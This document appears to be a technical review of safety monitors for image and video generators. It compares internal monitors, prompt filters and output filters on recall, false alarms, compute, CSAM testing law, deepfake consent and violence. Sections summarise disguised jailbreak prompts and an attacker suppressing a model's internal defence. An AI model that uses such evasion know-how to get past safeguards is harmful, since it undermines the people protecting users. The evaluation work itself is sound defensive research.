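CSTI's test is stricter because Li and colleagues held every detector to a 5% false-positive rate. CSTI caught 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts on five generators. The next-best detector was always another internal monitor, 4 to 16 percentage points behind. The three prompt filters caught only 25% to 43%.

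Those averages give nudity and violence equal weight, which lowers the scores of filters that detect violence poorly. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I caught 59% of the nudity prompts but only 21% of the violence prompts. The 5% rate comes from 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Prompt filters can do much better with suitable training. Wang and colleagues trained a text classifier on prompts like those in their test, none of which were disguised. It flagged 93% to 98% of the prompts that produced unsafe pictures, but also 35% to 47% of those that produced harmless ones. On undisguised prompts, the main advantage of looking inside the generator may therefore be fewer needless refusals rather than higher recall.

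### Labels, style and other distortions

Adding an output filter to the IGD or CSTI tests would not have produced a fair comparison, because those tests label each run by its prompt. Liu and colleagues classified only 32% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts as unsafe. A perfect output filter would pass the other 68%, but a test labelled by prompt would count each of those as a miss, giving the filter a recall of 32%.

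The results for OpenAI's text moderation suggest that test design matters a lot. On prompts disguised by the same method, its AUC was above 0.999 in Yang and colleagues' test and 0.59 in Liu and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues counted every disguised prompt as unsafe and mixed in ordinary photo captions, so a high score only required separating strange prompts from everyday ones. Liu and colleagues labelled the pictures, so scoring well meant predicting which disguised prompts would produce unsafe ones. Each team also created its own set of prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

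Differences in style can also make a detector look better than it is. IGD may partly have learned to recognise the everyday scenes described in COCO captions, and Wukong's training also included harmless captions from COCO.

Li and colleagues tested for false alarms with 1,600 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, after adapting each trainable detector on 200 similar prompts. IGD wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless prompts and Wukong 18% to 20%. CSTI flagged 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These rates are hard to interpret fully because the paper doesn't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors caught. Still, IGD and Wukong seem to have more trouble with harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones than their results on everyday captions suggest.

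A smaller problem is that balanced test sets raise F1. About half of the pictures in the *InGuard* test were unsafe, so both the latent detector and the image classifier would have a much lower F1 on a service where prohibited pictures are rare.

The age of the generator matters most for IGD. Its 92.45% figure comes from Stable Diffusion v1.5, and its recall was clearly lower on the two newer transformers in the CSTI tests. CSTI, FlowGuard and *InGuard* have all been tested on more recent models.

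### Disguised prompts and deliberate evasion

The disguised prompts in these studies come from a few published attacks. Their designers mostly wanted to get past prompt filters or recover content that concept erasure had removed, and had no reason to evade a monitor inside the generator. High recall on these prompts shows that the monitors detect prohibited content despite unusual wording. This is an advantage over prompt filters but not over output filters, which never read the prompt.

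The monitors do well on disguised prompts, but their results vary. When Liu and colleagues labelled the finished pictures, Wukong's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.92 on three sets of disguised prompts, slightly below its range on ordinary prompts. CSTI's lowest recall on disguised prompts was 78.4%, on one collection with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. IGD did better on disguised prompts than on plain ones, but its disguised prompts were all sexual, while the plain ones covered seven categories.

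Some of these attacks no longer work well. Wang and colleagues ran two of the collections through five current generators. Prompts from one collection still produced pornographic pictures 45% to 60% of the time, but prompts from the other did so only 1% to 26% of the time. Recall on old attack prompts is therefore a poor measure of protection on a new generator.

None of the five image studies tested an attacker who targets the monitor itself. The closest test is in *AEGIS* (2026), where an attacker who knew how an internal defence worked could partly suppress the activations that the defence acts on, but almost never obtained an unsafe image. That defence changes the generation, so its success doesn't show that a detector that only reads activations would resist such an attacker.

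### How much computation does early stopping save?

CSTI determines whether to stop a run after step 15 of 50. On the five generators that Li and colleagues timed, a stopped run took 61% to 72% less time than a full run. With Z-Image, a full run took 62.4 seconds on their hardware and a stopped run took 23.5 seconds.

But harmless runs continue to the end and save nothing. The saving across the whole service is

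total saving = q · s − c

The symbols mean the following:

- q is the share of runs that the monitor stops.
- s is the share of a run's time that stopping saves.
- c is the monitor's own cost on every run, as a share of the time for a full run.

If CSTI stops 1% of runs and adds negligible time itself, it reduces total running time by 0.6% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues don't report how long a full run takes with the monitor on, so the net saving could be smaller.

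Wukong's published times show how c can cancel the benefit. The times for the parts of a full run add up to about 7.9 seconds, and the classifier adds 0.124 seconds, or 1.6%. A run stopped at step 10 takes 1.9 seconds. Wukong therefore has to stop about 2% of runs before it saves any computation. If it stopped 1%, it would increase total computation by about 0.8%. A faster classifier would lower that threshold, as would using Wukong in place of an output filter that takes just as long.

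These small savings also weaken the case for deciding as early as possible. If CSTI used step 5 alone, it would skip 90% of the denoising in a stopped run instead of 70%. With 1% of runs stopped, that saves another 0.2% of the service's denoising, but average recall at a 5% false-positive rate falls from 94.5% to 86.8%. Waiting for the finished pictures would give up only the 0.7% of denoising that CSTI saves now. When prohibited requests are rare, even a small gain in accuracy is probably worth the extra computation.

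The saving grows with the share of runs the monitor stops. If CSTI stopped 20%, the total saving would be 12% to 14%. That could happen during a wave of automated attempts, or on a service that attracts many users who want prohibited pictures. A prompt filter placed first would reduce the share by refusing obvious requests before the run starts. False alarms increase the share, but stopping a picture that a customer legitimately wanted doesn't really count as a saving, especially if the customer tries again.

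Stopping a run saves more time for video than for images, but the percentage of time saved across the service still depends on how many runs the monitor stops.

### Keeping the detectors up to date

A provider can use the same output filter for every generator it runs. Most internal monitors must be retrained for each generator, and CSTI also needs a separate detector for each prohibited concept. Li and colleagues' tests covered five generators and two concepts, which required ten detectors. Each detector also adds false alarms, so running the nudity and violence detectors together, each with a 5% false-positive rate, could wrongly stop up to 10% of harmless requests.

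Fitting one CSTI detector takes fairly little compute. It requires 400 training prompts and 200 more to set the threshold, and each run can end at step 15. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, the runs would take about 19 minutes with SDXL and just under four hours with Z-Image. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the labels come from the prompts.

A detector that predicts the finished picture needs much more data. Wang and colleagues measured generation times of 5 to 28 seconds, depending on the model. Generating 50,000 training examples one at a time on one processor would therefore take from about three days to more than two weeks. Generating 5,000 would take between seven hours and a day and a half, but the detector would be less accurate. The labelling model also has to examine each finished picture.

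FlowGuard avoids most of this work, but its recall is lower on some new generators. In their main tests, Yang, Pan and colleagues needed only 2,000 unlabelled examples per model to fit its linear decoder.

Output filters need maintenance too. The image classifier that narrowly beat the latent detector in the *InGuard* test had been retrained for each generator, so that result doesn't show how well one shared filter would do. Earlier tests found that most filters trained on real photographs lost accuracy on generated pictures. Output filters are still easier to move between generators than internal monitors, because every generator produces ordinary pixels, while latents and activations differ from model to model. A filter that judges pictures against a written policy can also apply a new rule without retraining, whereas CSTI would need another detector for each generator.

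### What could a combination gain?

A provider doesn't have to choose between the two. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they make different mistakes, and the rates for Z-Image-Turbo give a sense of the possible range. If the latent detector and the image classifier made independent errors, the combinations would perform as follows:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
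| Image classifier alone | 95.5% | 8.8% |
| Block if either flags the picture | 99.8% | 17.3% |
| Block only if both flag it | 91.2% | 0.8% |

These are best cases. If the two detectors made exactly the same mistakes, combining them would change nothing. The detectors in the *InGuard* test would probably share many mistakes, since they use the same network design and learned from the same labels. In the video tests, adding a finished-clip detector to 20 early votes did not improve detection.

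A monitor that responds to the request, such as CSTI, would probably make mistakes that are more independent of the output filter's than those of a monitor that predicts the picture. But using it alone to decide what to block would lead to more needless refusals.

The two rules also differ in how much computation they save. If either detector can block a picture, the monitor can stop a suspicious run immediately. If both have to agree, every suspicious run must finish before the output filter can check it, so detecting it early saves no denoising.

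A cascade with two thresholds would combine some benefits of internal monitoring and output filtering. The monitor would stop a run only when its score was very high. Runs with middling scores would finish, and a large vision-language model would check their pictures. Pictures from low-scoring runs would go through a lighter output filter, which could still catch prohibited content that the monitor had missed. If a tenth of the runs had middling scores, the large model would examine only a tenth of the pictures. None of the five image studies has measured the accuracy or compute requirements of such a cascade.

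## Why do child abuse imagery, non-consensual deepfakes and violence need different detectors?

The recall figures so far are mostly for nudity or for a mixed category of unsafe content. A provider has to make narrower decisions, which depend on things a nudity or gore detector doesn't measure: whether the person in a sexual image looks like a child, whether a real adult shown in one consented, or what a bloody image is for.

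### Building a CSAM detector without CSAM

Developers normally train a detector on labelled examples of its target and test it on others, but most of them would commit a crime by training one on CSAM. They have therefore trained the published internal monitors on adult nudity or general collections of unsafe content. Li and colleagues built CSTI detectors for nudity and violence, and none of LVD's five categories separates children from adults.

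The restriction affects internal monitors more than output filters. Police forces and hotlines lawfully hold abuse images and can test an output filter on them, but an internal monitor also needs values from inside a generator. Someone with lawful access could get these by encoding the files into latents, much as Wang and colleagues did with ordinary pictures for *InGuard*. But CSTI measures how the network responds to a prompt, so testing it on CSAM would mean running a generator on requests for CSAM.

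Stopping each run at step 15 might not keep the tester within the law. British law treats stored data as an indecent photograph if it can be converted into one, and a decoder can turn a predicted clean latent into a preview. This is one reason researchers are interested in auditing models without generating images.

The usual substitute combines two detectors, one for apparent age and one for sexual content. The filter flags a picture if

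a > τₐ and x > τₓ

The symbols mean the following:

- a is a score for how likely it is that someone in the picture appears to be under 18.
- x is a score for sexual content.
- τₐ and τₓ are the thresholds for the two scores.

Developers can lawfully train the age detector on ordinary photographs of people of known ages and the sexual-content detector on adult pornography. The special-care rule in Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter was a simple version of this two-part approach.

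### What two accurate detectors can miss

If the age detector has recall rₐ and the sexual-content detector has recall rₓ, then the recall of the combination lies between two limits:

rₐ + rₓ − 1 ≤ combined recall ≤ the smaller of rₐ and rₓ

As a made-up example, if an age detector caught 90% of CSAM and a sexual content detector caught 95%, a system that required both detectors to fire would catch between 85% and 90%. If their errors were independent, it would catch 85.5%.

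These limits hold only if both recall figures apply to CSAM, and the available figures come from other images. The age detector's 90% would come from ordinary photographs, mostly of clothed people with visible faces, and the sexual-content detector's 95% would come from images of adults. CSAM differs from both sets of test images because the face may be hidden and a child's body has different proportions from an adult's. If the sexual-content detector caught only 60% of sexual images of children, the two detectors combined could catch at most 60%, and no test on lawful images would reveal the drop.

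Police, hotlines and some companies can measure the real figure, but they have published little. An average can also hide differences between groups of victims. For example, the recall of OpenAI's CSAM classifier varies by race.

False alarms are easier to study because the pictures that cause them are legal. Some come from pornography with adults who look young, and others from ordinary pictures of children at the beach or in the bath. The ordinary pictures are a problem for any filter that relies on a general nudity detector. When Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in pictures from FLUX.1-dev, bellies, armpits and feet made up 44% of the total before suppression. A filter that treats those parts as sexual content and uses an age detector to recognise children would flag many holiday photographs.

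The two scores may also come from different people. For example, a picture of a nude adult beside a clothed child can exceed both thresholds. An output filter can check each person separately. A pair of CSTI detectors, one for children and one for nudity, couldn't determine whether both properties belonged to the same person, because CSTI discards positions. Detectors that read attention maps or previews keep the positions, so they could in principle check this.

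Apparent age is probably harder to read early in a run than nudity. A rough outline can show a naked body, but the difference between a 16-year-old and a 20-year-old may depend on details of the face, which form late. FlowGuard removes fine detail from its previews. None of the main studies of internal monitors measures how early age becomes readable.

An invented person has no actual age, so the decision must be based on how old they look. A provider can allow for errors by setting the limit higher, for example by blocking sexual pictures of anyone who looks under 25. This would catch more borderline cases but also block many pictures of adults. A provider that bars all sexual content can block on the sexual-content score alone and use the age score only to decide what to report to the authorities. The accuracy of the age detector matters most on services that allow adult pornography.

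### Permission to test

Without a legal defence for testing, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail", according to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by allowing the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences they would otherwise commit. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow it to be suspended or withdrawn, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offence.

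The defence can extend beyond CSAM to the other offences listed in the Act, which include possessing extreme pornography and creating a fake intimate image of an adult. Hanson (2025) proposed this wider scope as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Ordinary gore is not on the list because researchers can already generate it legally.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but nobody can rely on the defence until the government has made regulations and authorised the tester. The related offence of making or supplying a CSAM generator was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act.

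The Act defines testing fairly narrowly, as investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. Under suitable regulations, an authorised tester could run a generator with and without its internal monitor and count how many prohibited images the monitor stopped, which would measure recall directly. Generating thousands of images to train a monitor fits the definition less well, although the Act also covers activities "in connection with" testing. The provision may therefore help more with measuring CSAM detectors than with improving them.

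In the United States, federal law had no equivalent testing defence as of 2025. The district court ruling on private possession of synthetic images offers little protection to a laboratory, because its work involves making such images and sharing them among staff. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two countries' laws. For companies that work in both countries, a British authorisation would not protect American staff from US prosecution.

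### Consent leaves no trace in the picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an adult and asks for a nude version. Whether or not the adult has consented, the same photograph, prompt, settings and random latent produce identical activations and pixels. A detector that reads only the activations and pixels must therefore classify the consensual and non-consensual pictures the same way. Its recall on the non-consensual pictures equals its false-positive rate on the consensual ones, and more training data can't change that.

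Deepfake detection software doesn't help either, because it estimates whether a picture or video is real. Pang and colleagues point out that everything a video generator produces counts as unreal for this purpose. The software would therefore put a generated landscape in the same category as a sexual deepfake.

Pang and colleagues did test LVD on what they call deepfake generation. They took pornographic prompts and replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with the names of five celebrities, which gave 50 prompts for each person. LVD's recall ranged from 78% to 98%:

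| Generator | Lowest recall for any celebrity | Highest | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 78% | 98% | 89% |
| AnimateDiff | 92% | 98% | 95% |
| VideoCrafter | 94% | 98% | 96% |

Each celebrity's result comes from only 50 prompts. The lowest is 39 detections out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 65% to 87%.

The test measures how well LVD detects pornography when the prompt contains a famous name. LVD's detectors were trained on unsafe clips without information about who was in them or whether that person had agreed. A similar clip of an invented person would probably have triggered them too. A test for missing consent would also need sexual clips that the person shown had approved, and LVD would have to let those through. Every clip in this test counted as prohibited, so there is no false-positive rate. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design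 LVD for deepfakes, and they don't mention checking whether the clips resembled the celebrities in their account of the test.

The results are still useful to a provider that bars all pornography, because they suggest that adding a famous name rarely hides pornographic content from the monitor. A provider that allows adult content needs other evidence.

### Recognising a person and an undressed photograph

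A provider can look for a real person in the prompt or in the picture. A prompt filter can compare names with a list of public figures, but it will miss a person the user describes without naming. A face-recognition network can convert the face in a finished picture into an embedding, which the provider can then compare with embeddings of reference photographs. Stable Diffusion's filter compares pictures with its fixed concepts in much the same way.

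Face matching becomes less reliable as the collection of reference photographs grows. If one comparison has a probability f of matching the wrong person, and the comparisons are independent, then the chance of at least one false match among N people is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f at one in a million, the chance is 0.5% for a list of 5,000 celebrities and 63% for a register of a million people. Stricter matching would lower the second figure but miss more genuine matches. A register of everyone would also require a company to hold biometric data on people who have never used its service. Identity matching is therefore more practical for celebrities than for the classmates and colleagues users may also target.

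An uploaded photograph makes private people easier to protect. The provider doesn't need to know who the person is, because it can compare the face in the upload with the face in the result. A simple detector for undressing flags an edit if

cos(f_in, f_out) > τ_f and x_out − x_in > τ_x

The symbols mean the following:

- f_in and f_out are the face embeddings of the uploaded photograph and the finished picture.
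- x_in and x_out are their scores for sexual content.
- τ_f and τ_x are thresholds.

The first condition means that the result still appears to show the same person, and the second that the edit made the picture more sexual. An internal monitor could estimate x_out before the picture is finished and stop the run, but it would need its own tests because most published monitors were tested on pictures generated from text. LVD's recall on one video generator also fell sharply under strict voting when the user supplied a picture.

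This detector still can't tell whether the person pictured has consented, since an adult may edit their own photograph. The provider needs information from outside the generator to establish consent. It could ask the user for a live selfie and compare it with the upload to check whether they are the person in the photograph. If the photograph shows someone else, the provider would need a record of that person's agreement. The EU requires consent to be specific, so the record would have to cover the kind of picture the user wants. A general permission to use the person's photographs wouldn't be enough.

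British law may create similar duties for services that publish pornography. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the government to review how these services verify the age and consent of the people shown, and it allows ministers to impose duties by regulation. Those duties may cover consent that someone later withdraws. A service couldn't meet such a duty with a classifier that examines pixels, because withdrawing consent doesn't change the picture.

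A simpler option is to refuse every sexual edit of a photograph that shows a real person. A detector can apply this rule without determining consent, but the rule also blocks adults who want to edit pictures of themselves. Another approach is to act against the tools themselves. The UK has created offences that cover nudification tools, which make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

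Consent is irrelevant when a sexual image shows a child. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that British under-18s are finding faked or manipulated sexual images of themselves. These deepfakes may also be CSAM, so detectors should check apparent age before consent, and a consent record should never override the age check.

### Violence depends on the purpose of the picture

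Researchers can lawfully collect and generate violent pictures, so they have plenty of training data. The difficulty is deciding which pictures to prohibit. A photograph of an open wound may belong in a surgical textbook, a news report or a collection meant to shock. Film-makers and history teachers also have reasons to ask for pictures of blood and weapons.

Internal monitors can recognise violent subjects, though generally less well than nudity. In Li and colleagues' tests, CSTI's average recall was four percentage points lower for violence, but the two averages cover different prompts. The nudity figure comes from six collections and the violence figure from only two, I2P and Ring-A-Bell. Those two collections supplied both kinds of prompt, so they allow a fairer comparison. The figures below are averages over the same five generators, at a 5% false-positive rate:

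| Detector | I2P: nudity | I2P: violence | Ring-A-Bell: nudity | Ring-A-Bell: violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 97.8% | 85.9% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| IGD | 91.6% | 76.3% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Wukong | 86.3% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 81.9% |
| Detect-and-Guide | 83.7% | 29.1% | 79.4% | 39.6% |

CSTI detected almost all the Ring-A-Bell prompts for both nudity and violence. On I2P, its recall was 12 percentage points lower for violence than for nudity. IGD showed the same pattern, with a gap of 15 points on I2P and none on Ring-A-Bell.

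The wording of the prompts may explain this. Zhang and colleagues observe that the attack prompts in Ring-A-Bell tend to combine several explicit risky concepts with little harmless context. I2P contains prompts that people wrote for an image generator, so violence may be only a small part of the scene. Some of the missed prompts may also have produced harmless pictures.

Detect-and-Guide works well for nudity but fails for violence. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, however, OpenAI's moderation service caught a much larger share of violent images than of sexual ones. Violence isn't always harder to detect, so a provider needs to measure a method's performance separately for each kind of content.

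In video, Pang and colleagues found similar detection accuracy for pornographic and violent clips. Political clips were harder to detect when the vote included only a few early steps, which the researchers attribute to having few training examples. With 20 steps, accuracy for political clips rose to nearly 95%.

### Blood, horror and weapons

Zhang and colleagues compared types of violent content in more detail using their attention-head method. They ran FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 prompts for blood, horror, weapons and drugs, with and without suppression, and counted the risky pictures with an automatic classifier. The table shows the number of risky pictures with suppression as a share of the number without it. The last column shows the best result among six other methods.

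| Content | Attention-head method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Horror | 52.3% | 82.4% |
| Weapons | 35.2% | 83.5% |
| Drugs | 22.7% | 78.3% |

These figures are not detection rates, since a picture may remain risky either because the method failed to recognise the concept or because it recognised the concept but weakened it too little. The choice of generator also explains part of the gap between the methods, since five of the six others were designed for U-Nets and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them.

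Horror was the hardest content to suppress. Blood and weapons usually appear in one part of the picture and often correspond to one word in the prompt, but horror can come from lighting, posture and setting together. Weakening the model's attention to a few words may therefore leave much of it in place. If this explanation is right, a detector that matches words to regions would have the same trouble with menace and cruelty.

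Suppressing more kinds of harmful content also changed harmless pictures more. Zhang and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. The score on harmless prompts was 0.07 when the method suppressed only sexual content and 0.12 when it suppressed all four kinds of harmful content.

Detecting blood or weapons, even perfectly, isn't enough to decide whether to block a picture. This method uses everyday objects as its safe references, so it can distinguish blood from a bicycle, but those references don't include permitted pictures of blood. A provider could add examples from medicine or history, but the same picture may be acceptable in one setting and prohibited in another.

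### Where the deciding information is

For CSAM, the finished picture gives the best evidence of apparent age, and organisations with lawful access can test an output filter on real abuse images. An internal monitor is still useful because it can stop a run before the provider's system completes an illegal picture. If a provider bars all sexual content, the monitor can stop any run that looks sexual. On a service that allows adult content, the monitor would also need to estimate age, and there is no public evidence that it can do so reliably at an early step.

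For deepfakes, the most important information is available before generation begins, in the uploaded photograph, the names in the prompt and any record of consent. If the provider has no record of consent, it can refuse to make a sexual picture of that person without running the generator. During generation, the provider can monitor the generator's activations for early signs that a harmless-sounding edit is turning sexual. Afterward, it can check whether the finished picture still resembles the person in the upload.

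Deciding whether a violent picture is allowed requires the finished picture, the request and the provider's written policy. A vision-language model can take all three as input. An internal monitor can flag generation runs that are likely to contain blood or weapons and send the finished pictures to that model. If the monitor stopped those runs itself, it would also block legitimate requests, such as those from a surgeon or a history teacher.

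## What do false alarms cost?

A monitor would mistakenly block surgeons, history teachers and other people making permitted requests. Nearly all requests on a large service are permitted, so even a fairly accurate detector can stop far more permitted requests than prohibited ones.

### A made-up million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited and 999,000 are permitted. The table shows three hypothetical arrangements, each starting with a monitor that has 95% recall.

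| Arrangement | Prohibited requests stopped | Permitted requests stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a 5% false-positive rate | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| The 5% monitor, then an independent check with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate | about 900 | about 500 | 64% |

The first monitor stops about 53 permitted requests for every prohibited one it stops. Its precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 1 in 100 requests were prohibited, precision would be 16%.

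The second check helps so much because each check multiplies the odds that a flagged request is prohibited:

odds = π/(1 − π) · r₁/f₁ · r₂/f₂

Here π is the base rate, r₁ and r₂ are the recall of the two checks, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates. The odds that a request is prohibited start at 1 to 999. The first check multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which gives about 1 to 53. The second multiplies them by 95, which gives about 1.8 to 1. But recall falls to 90%, so the combined checks miss about 100 of the 1,000 prohibited requests.

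This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, and they rarely do. The only permitted requests that reach the second check are those the first one flagged, and those are the hard cases. Both detectors may misclassify a nude model in a drawing class as sexual for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of these requests instead of 1%, it would stop 9,990 of them, and precision would be 8%. A provider therefore needs to test the second check on the first check's false alarms, because a random sample of permitted requests would understate its false-alarm rate.

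### Published rates

The 5% false alarm rate in the example is realistic for current internal monitors, since Li and colleagues used it to compare CSTI with its rivals. But Yang and colleagues found that when IGD caught 95% of plainly worded prohibited prompts, it also flagged 26% of photo captions, which should be easy to pass. On the made-up service, IGD would stop about 261,000 permitted requests to stop 950 prohibited ones.

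IGD's false-positive rate also depends on which unsafe prompts it has to catch. With a separate threshold for each category, the rate was about 7% for disguised sexual prompts, 11% for "shocking" prompts, 26% for sexual ones and 29% for self-harm. The harmless captions came from the same collection each time, but each threshold had to be low enough to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts in its category. A provider that extends a monitor to milder content may therefore get more false alarms.

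Output filters can have much lower false-positive rates. OpenAI's moderation service had a 0.2% false-positive rate and 30% recall for sexual images, which would give a precision of about 13% on the hypothetical service.

Neither IGD's test nor CSTI's is large enough to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Li and colleagues used 300 in their main test, and Yang and colleagues used 647 in their test of plainly worded prompts.

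### Harmless prompts that look prohibited

A monitor's false alarm rate on photo captions reveals little about its rate on harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,600 such requests in nine categories, including sexual content, violence, self-harm and privacy. One is for an image of a school nurse handing out leaflets on safe sex, and another is for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

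They started with harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from an existing test of language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, rewrote these as image requests. For violence and discrimination, it wrote new prompts because the existing questions were too mild or too silly to trigger a refusal. It then removed prompts that had become harmful. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with at least 92% of the model's "harmless" labels in each.

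In the last step, the researchers selected difficult prompts by giving each one eight times to Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, and keeping only those it refused often enough. The refusal rates on OVERT therefore measure how often models refuse prompts near the boundary of what a provider permits, and are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

Cheng and colleagues tested four image generators, one of them in two versions, on a smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts and on harmful counterparts to them. All of these systems are now old. A safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

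| System | Harmless sexual-content prompts refused | Harmless violence prompts refused | All harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 32.5% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 34.0% | 15.0% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 34.0% | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 62.0% | 86.5% | 35.9% | 62.2% |
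| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Some of these refusals may have been correct, because a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful picture, but that can't explain most of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused few of the sexual-content prompts, and three vision-language models classified only 6% of its results as harmful by majority vote.

Systems that responded safely to more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but the table also shows that a better detector can improve both figures. The developers' version of DALL-E 3 responded safely to more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and refused fewer harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues credit DALL-E 3's text filter, which uses a language model and so depends less on individual words.

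Prompt wording still caused errors in some systems. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4% of the harmful versions. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT also refused the harmless versions more often.

Li and colleagues drew on these 1,800 prompts for the test in which CSTI flagged 5% to 8% of harmless requests, IGD about 16% and Wukong 18% to 20%. GuardT2I and an NSFW text classifier, two prompt filters that they didn't adapt to the benchmark, flagged 26% to 38%.

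CSTI's false-alarm rate may be higher than its average on sexual and violent prompts. The 1,800 prompts are split equally among the nine categories, and many have nothing to do with nudity or violence. One, for example, asks for a web page showing the public telephone number of Buckingham Palace. If all of CSTI's false alarms fell on the sexual and violent prompts, its rate on those would be 24% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 37% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Those are upper limits, and Li and colleagues don't give the figures by category.

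### Choosing a threshold from harmless examples

CSTI sets its threshold using only 200 harmless prompts. If a new harmless request comes from the same source as those prompts, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. CSTI stops the request only if it ranks in the top 15, which has a probability of 15/201, or about 7.5%.

The 7.5% is an average over all the sets of 200 harmless prompts that the provider might have drawn. For any particular set, the long-run rate would usually fall between about 4% and 11%. The size of the set also limits how strict the rule can be. If the provider wanted a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a rule based on 200 prompts would never stop anything, because CSTI's p(s) can't go below 1/201, or about 0.5%. The provider would need at least 999 harmless prompts.

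The guarantee fails when the new requests differ from the calibration prompts. It requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new prompts together would make no statistical difference. A medical school opening an account would break this condition, and so would a surge in requests for Halloween pictures. An update to the generator can also break it by changing the activations, even if the requests stay the same. Such a mismatch may be why the single-step versions of CSTI exceeded their 7.5% limit.

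Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to harmless requests as a whole, not to each kind. Suppose a monitor flags 50% of harmless medical requests and 1% of other harmless requests. If a tenth of harmless requests are medical, the overall rate is 5.9%, which meets the target even though half of the medical requests fail. A provider can detect this by setting aside calibration prompts for each important group of users and checking each group's rate separately.

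### Who bears the cost

False alarms affect artists, among others, because nudity has a long history in art. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows four pictures generated from I2P's sexual prompts, and all four look like classical paintings. A service that permits artistic nudity would have to count alarms on such pictures as false. The OVERT results suggest that teachers and health workers can be refused because of the subject alone, as with the school nurse.

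Detectors also flag some people's bodies more readily than others, as Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter did with Donald Trump's. A filter that treated everything NudeNet detects as nudity would wrongly flag images of swimmers and dancers. Li and colleagues don't break down CSTI's false alarms by the sex, skin colour or body size of the people shown, so it remains unclear whether internal monitors have similar biases.

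False alarms harm a user more if the provider also punishes repeated flags. Suppose a service suspends any account with three flags, and a user makes 100 harmless requests. If errors are independent, the chance of suspension is 88% at a 5% false-positive rate and about 0.015% at a 0.1% rate. Real errors cluster by subject, so a medical illustrator could reach three flags in an afternoon while most users are never flagged.

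False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At 30 seconds each, checking all 50,900 flags from the first monitor in the made-up example would take 424 hours. The second check would reduce the flags to about 1,400, which would take about 12 hours to review.

The most serious harm comes from reporting an innocent person to the authorities. In the United States, providers send reports of suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). A Verizon customer named Lawshe sued the company and its storage contractor, Synchronoss, over two such reports. Hash matching had flagged two images he had stored. According to the court's order, published by Justia, he alleged that the images were legal pornography showing consenting adults.

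According to *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Verizon and its vendor, Synchronoss, reported matches instantly, with no human review. The hash list marked one image as "apparent" CSAM and the other as "unconfirmed". Lawshe, who is suing the companies, alleges that Synchronoss nevertheless told NCMEC it had viewed the unconfirmed image and that the image showed a prepubescent child. Investigators arrested him. The court has let the case continue but has not yet decided whether his account is true.

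Verizon asked the court to reconsider. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, Verizon denied that NCMEC tells it which images are unconfirmed and warned that liability could discourage companies from looking for CSAM at all. Lawshe replied that false leads harm people. Both concerns are reasonable, and a human check before each report would address much of the conflict. The case involved hash matching, which is normally far more precise than a classifier judging new pictures, so automatic reports based on an internal monitor's score would be even harder to justify.

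A false report also takes time at the hotline and often at law enforcement agencies. NCMEC must review each report and then make it available to at least one such agency, under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Since December 2025, it must also pass on all the supplemental data in the report, according to the Code's amendment notes.

### A stopped run leaves less evidence

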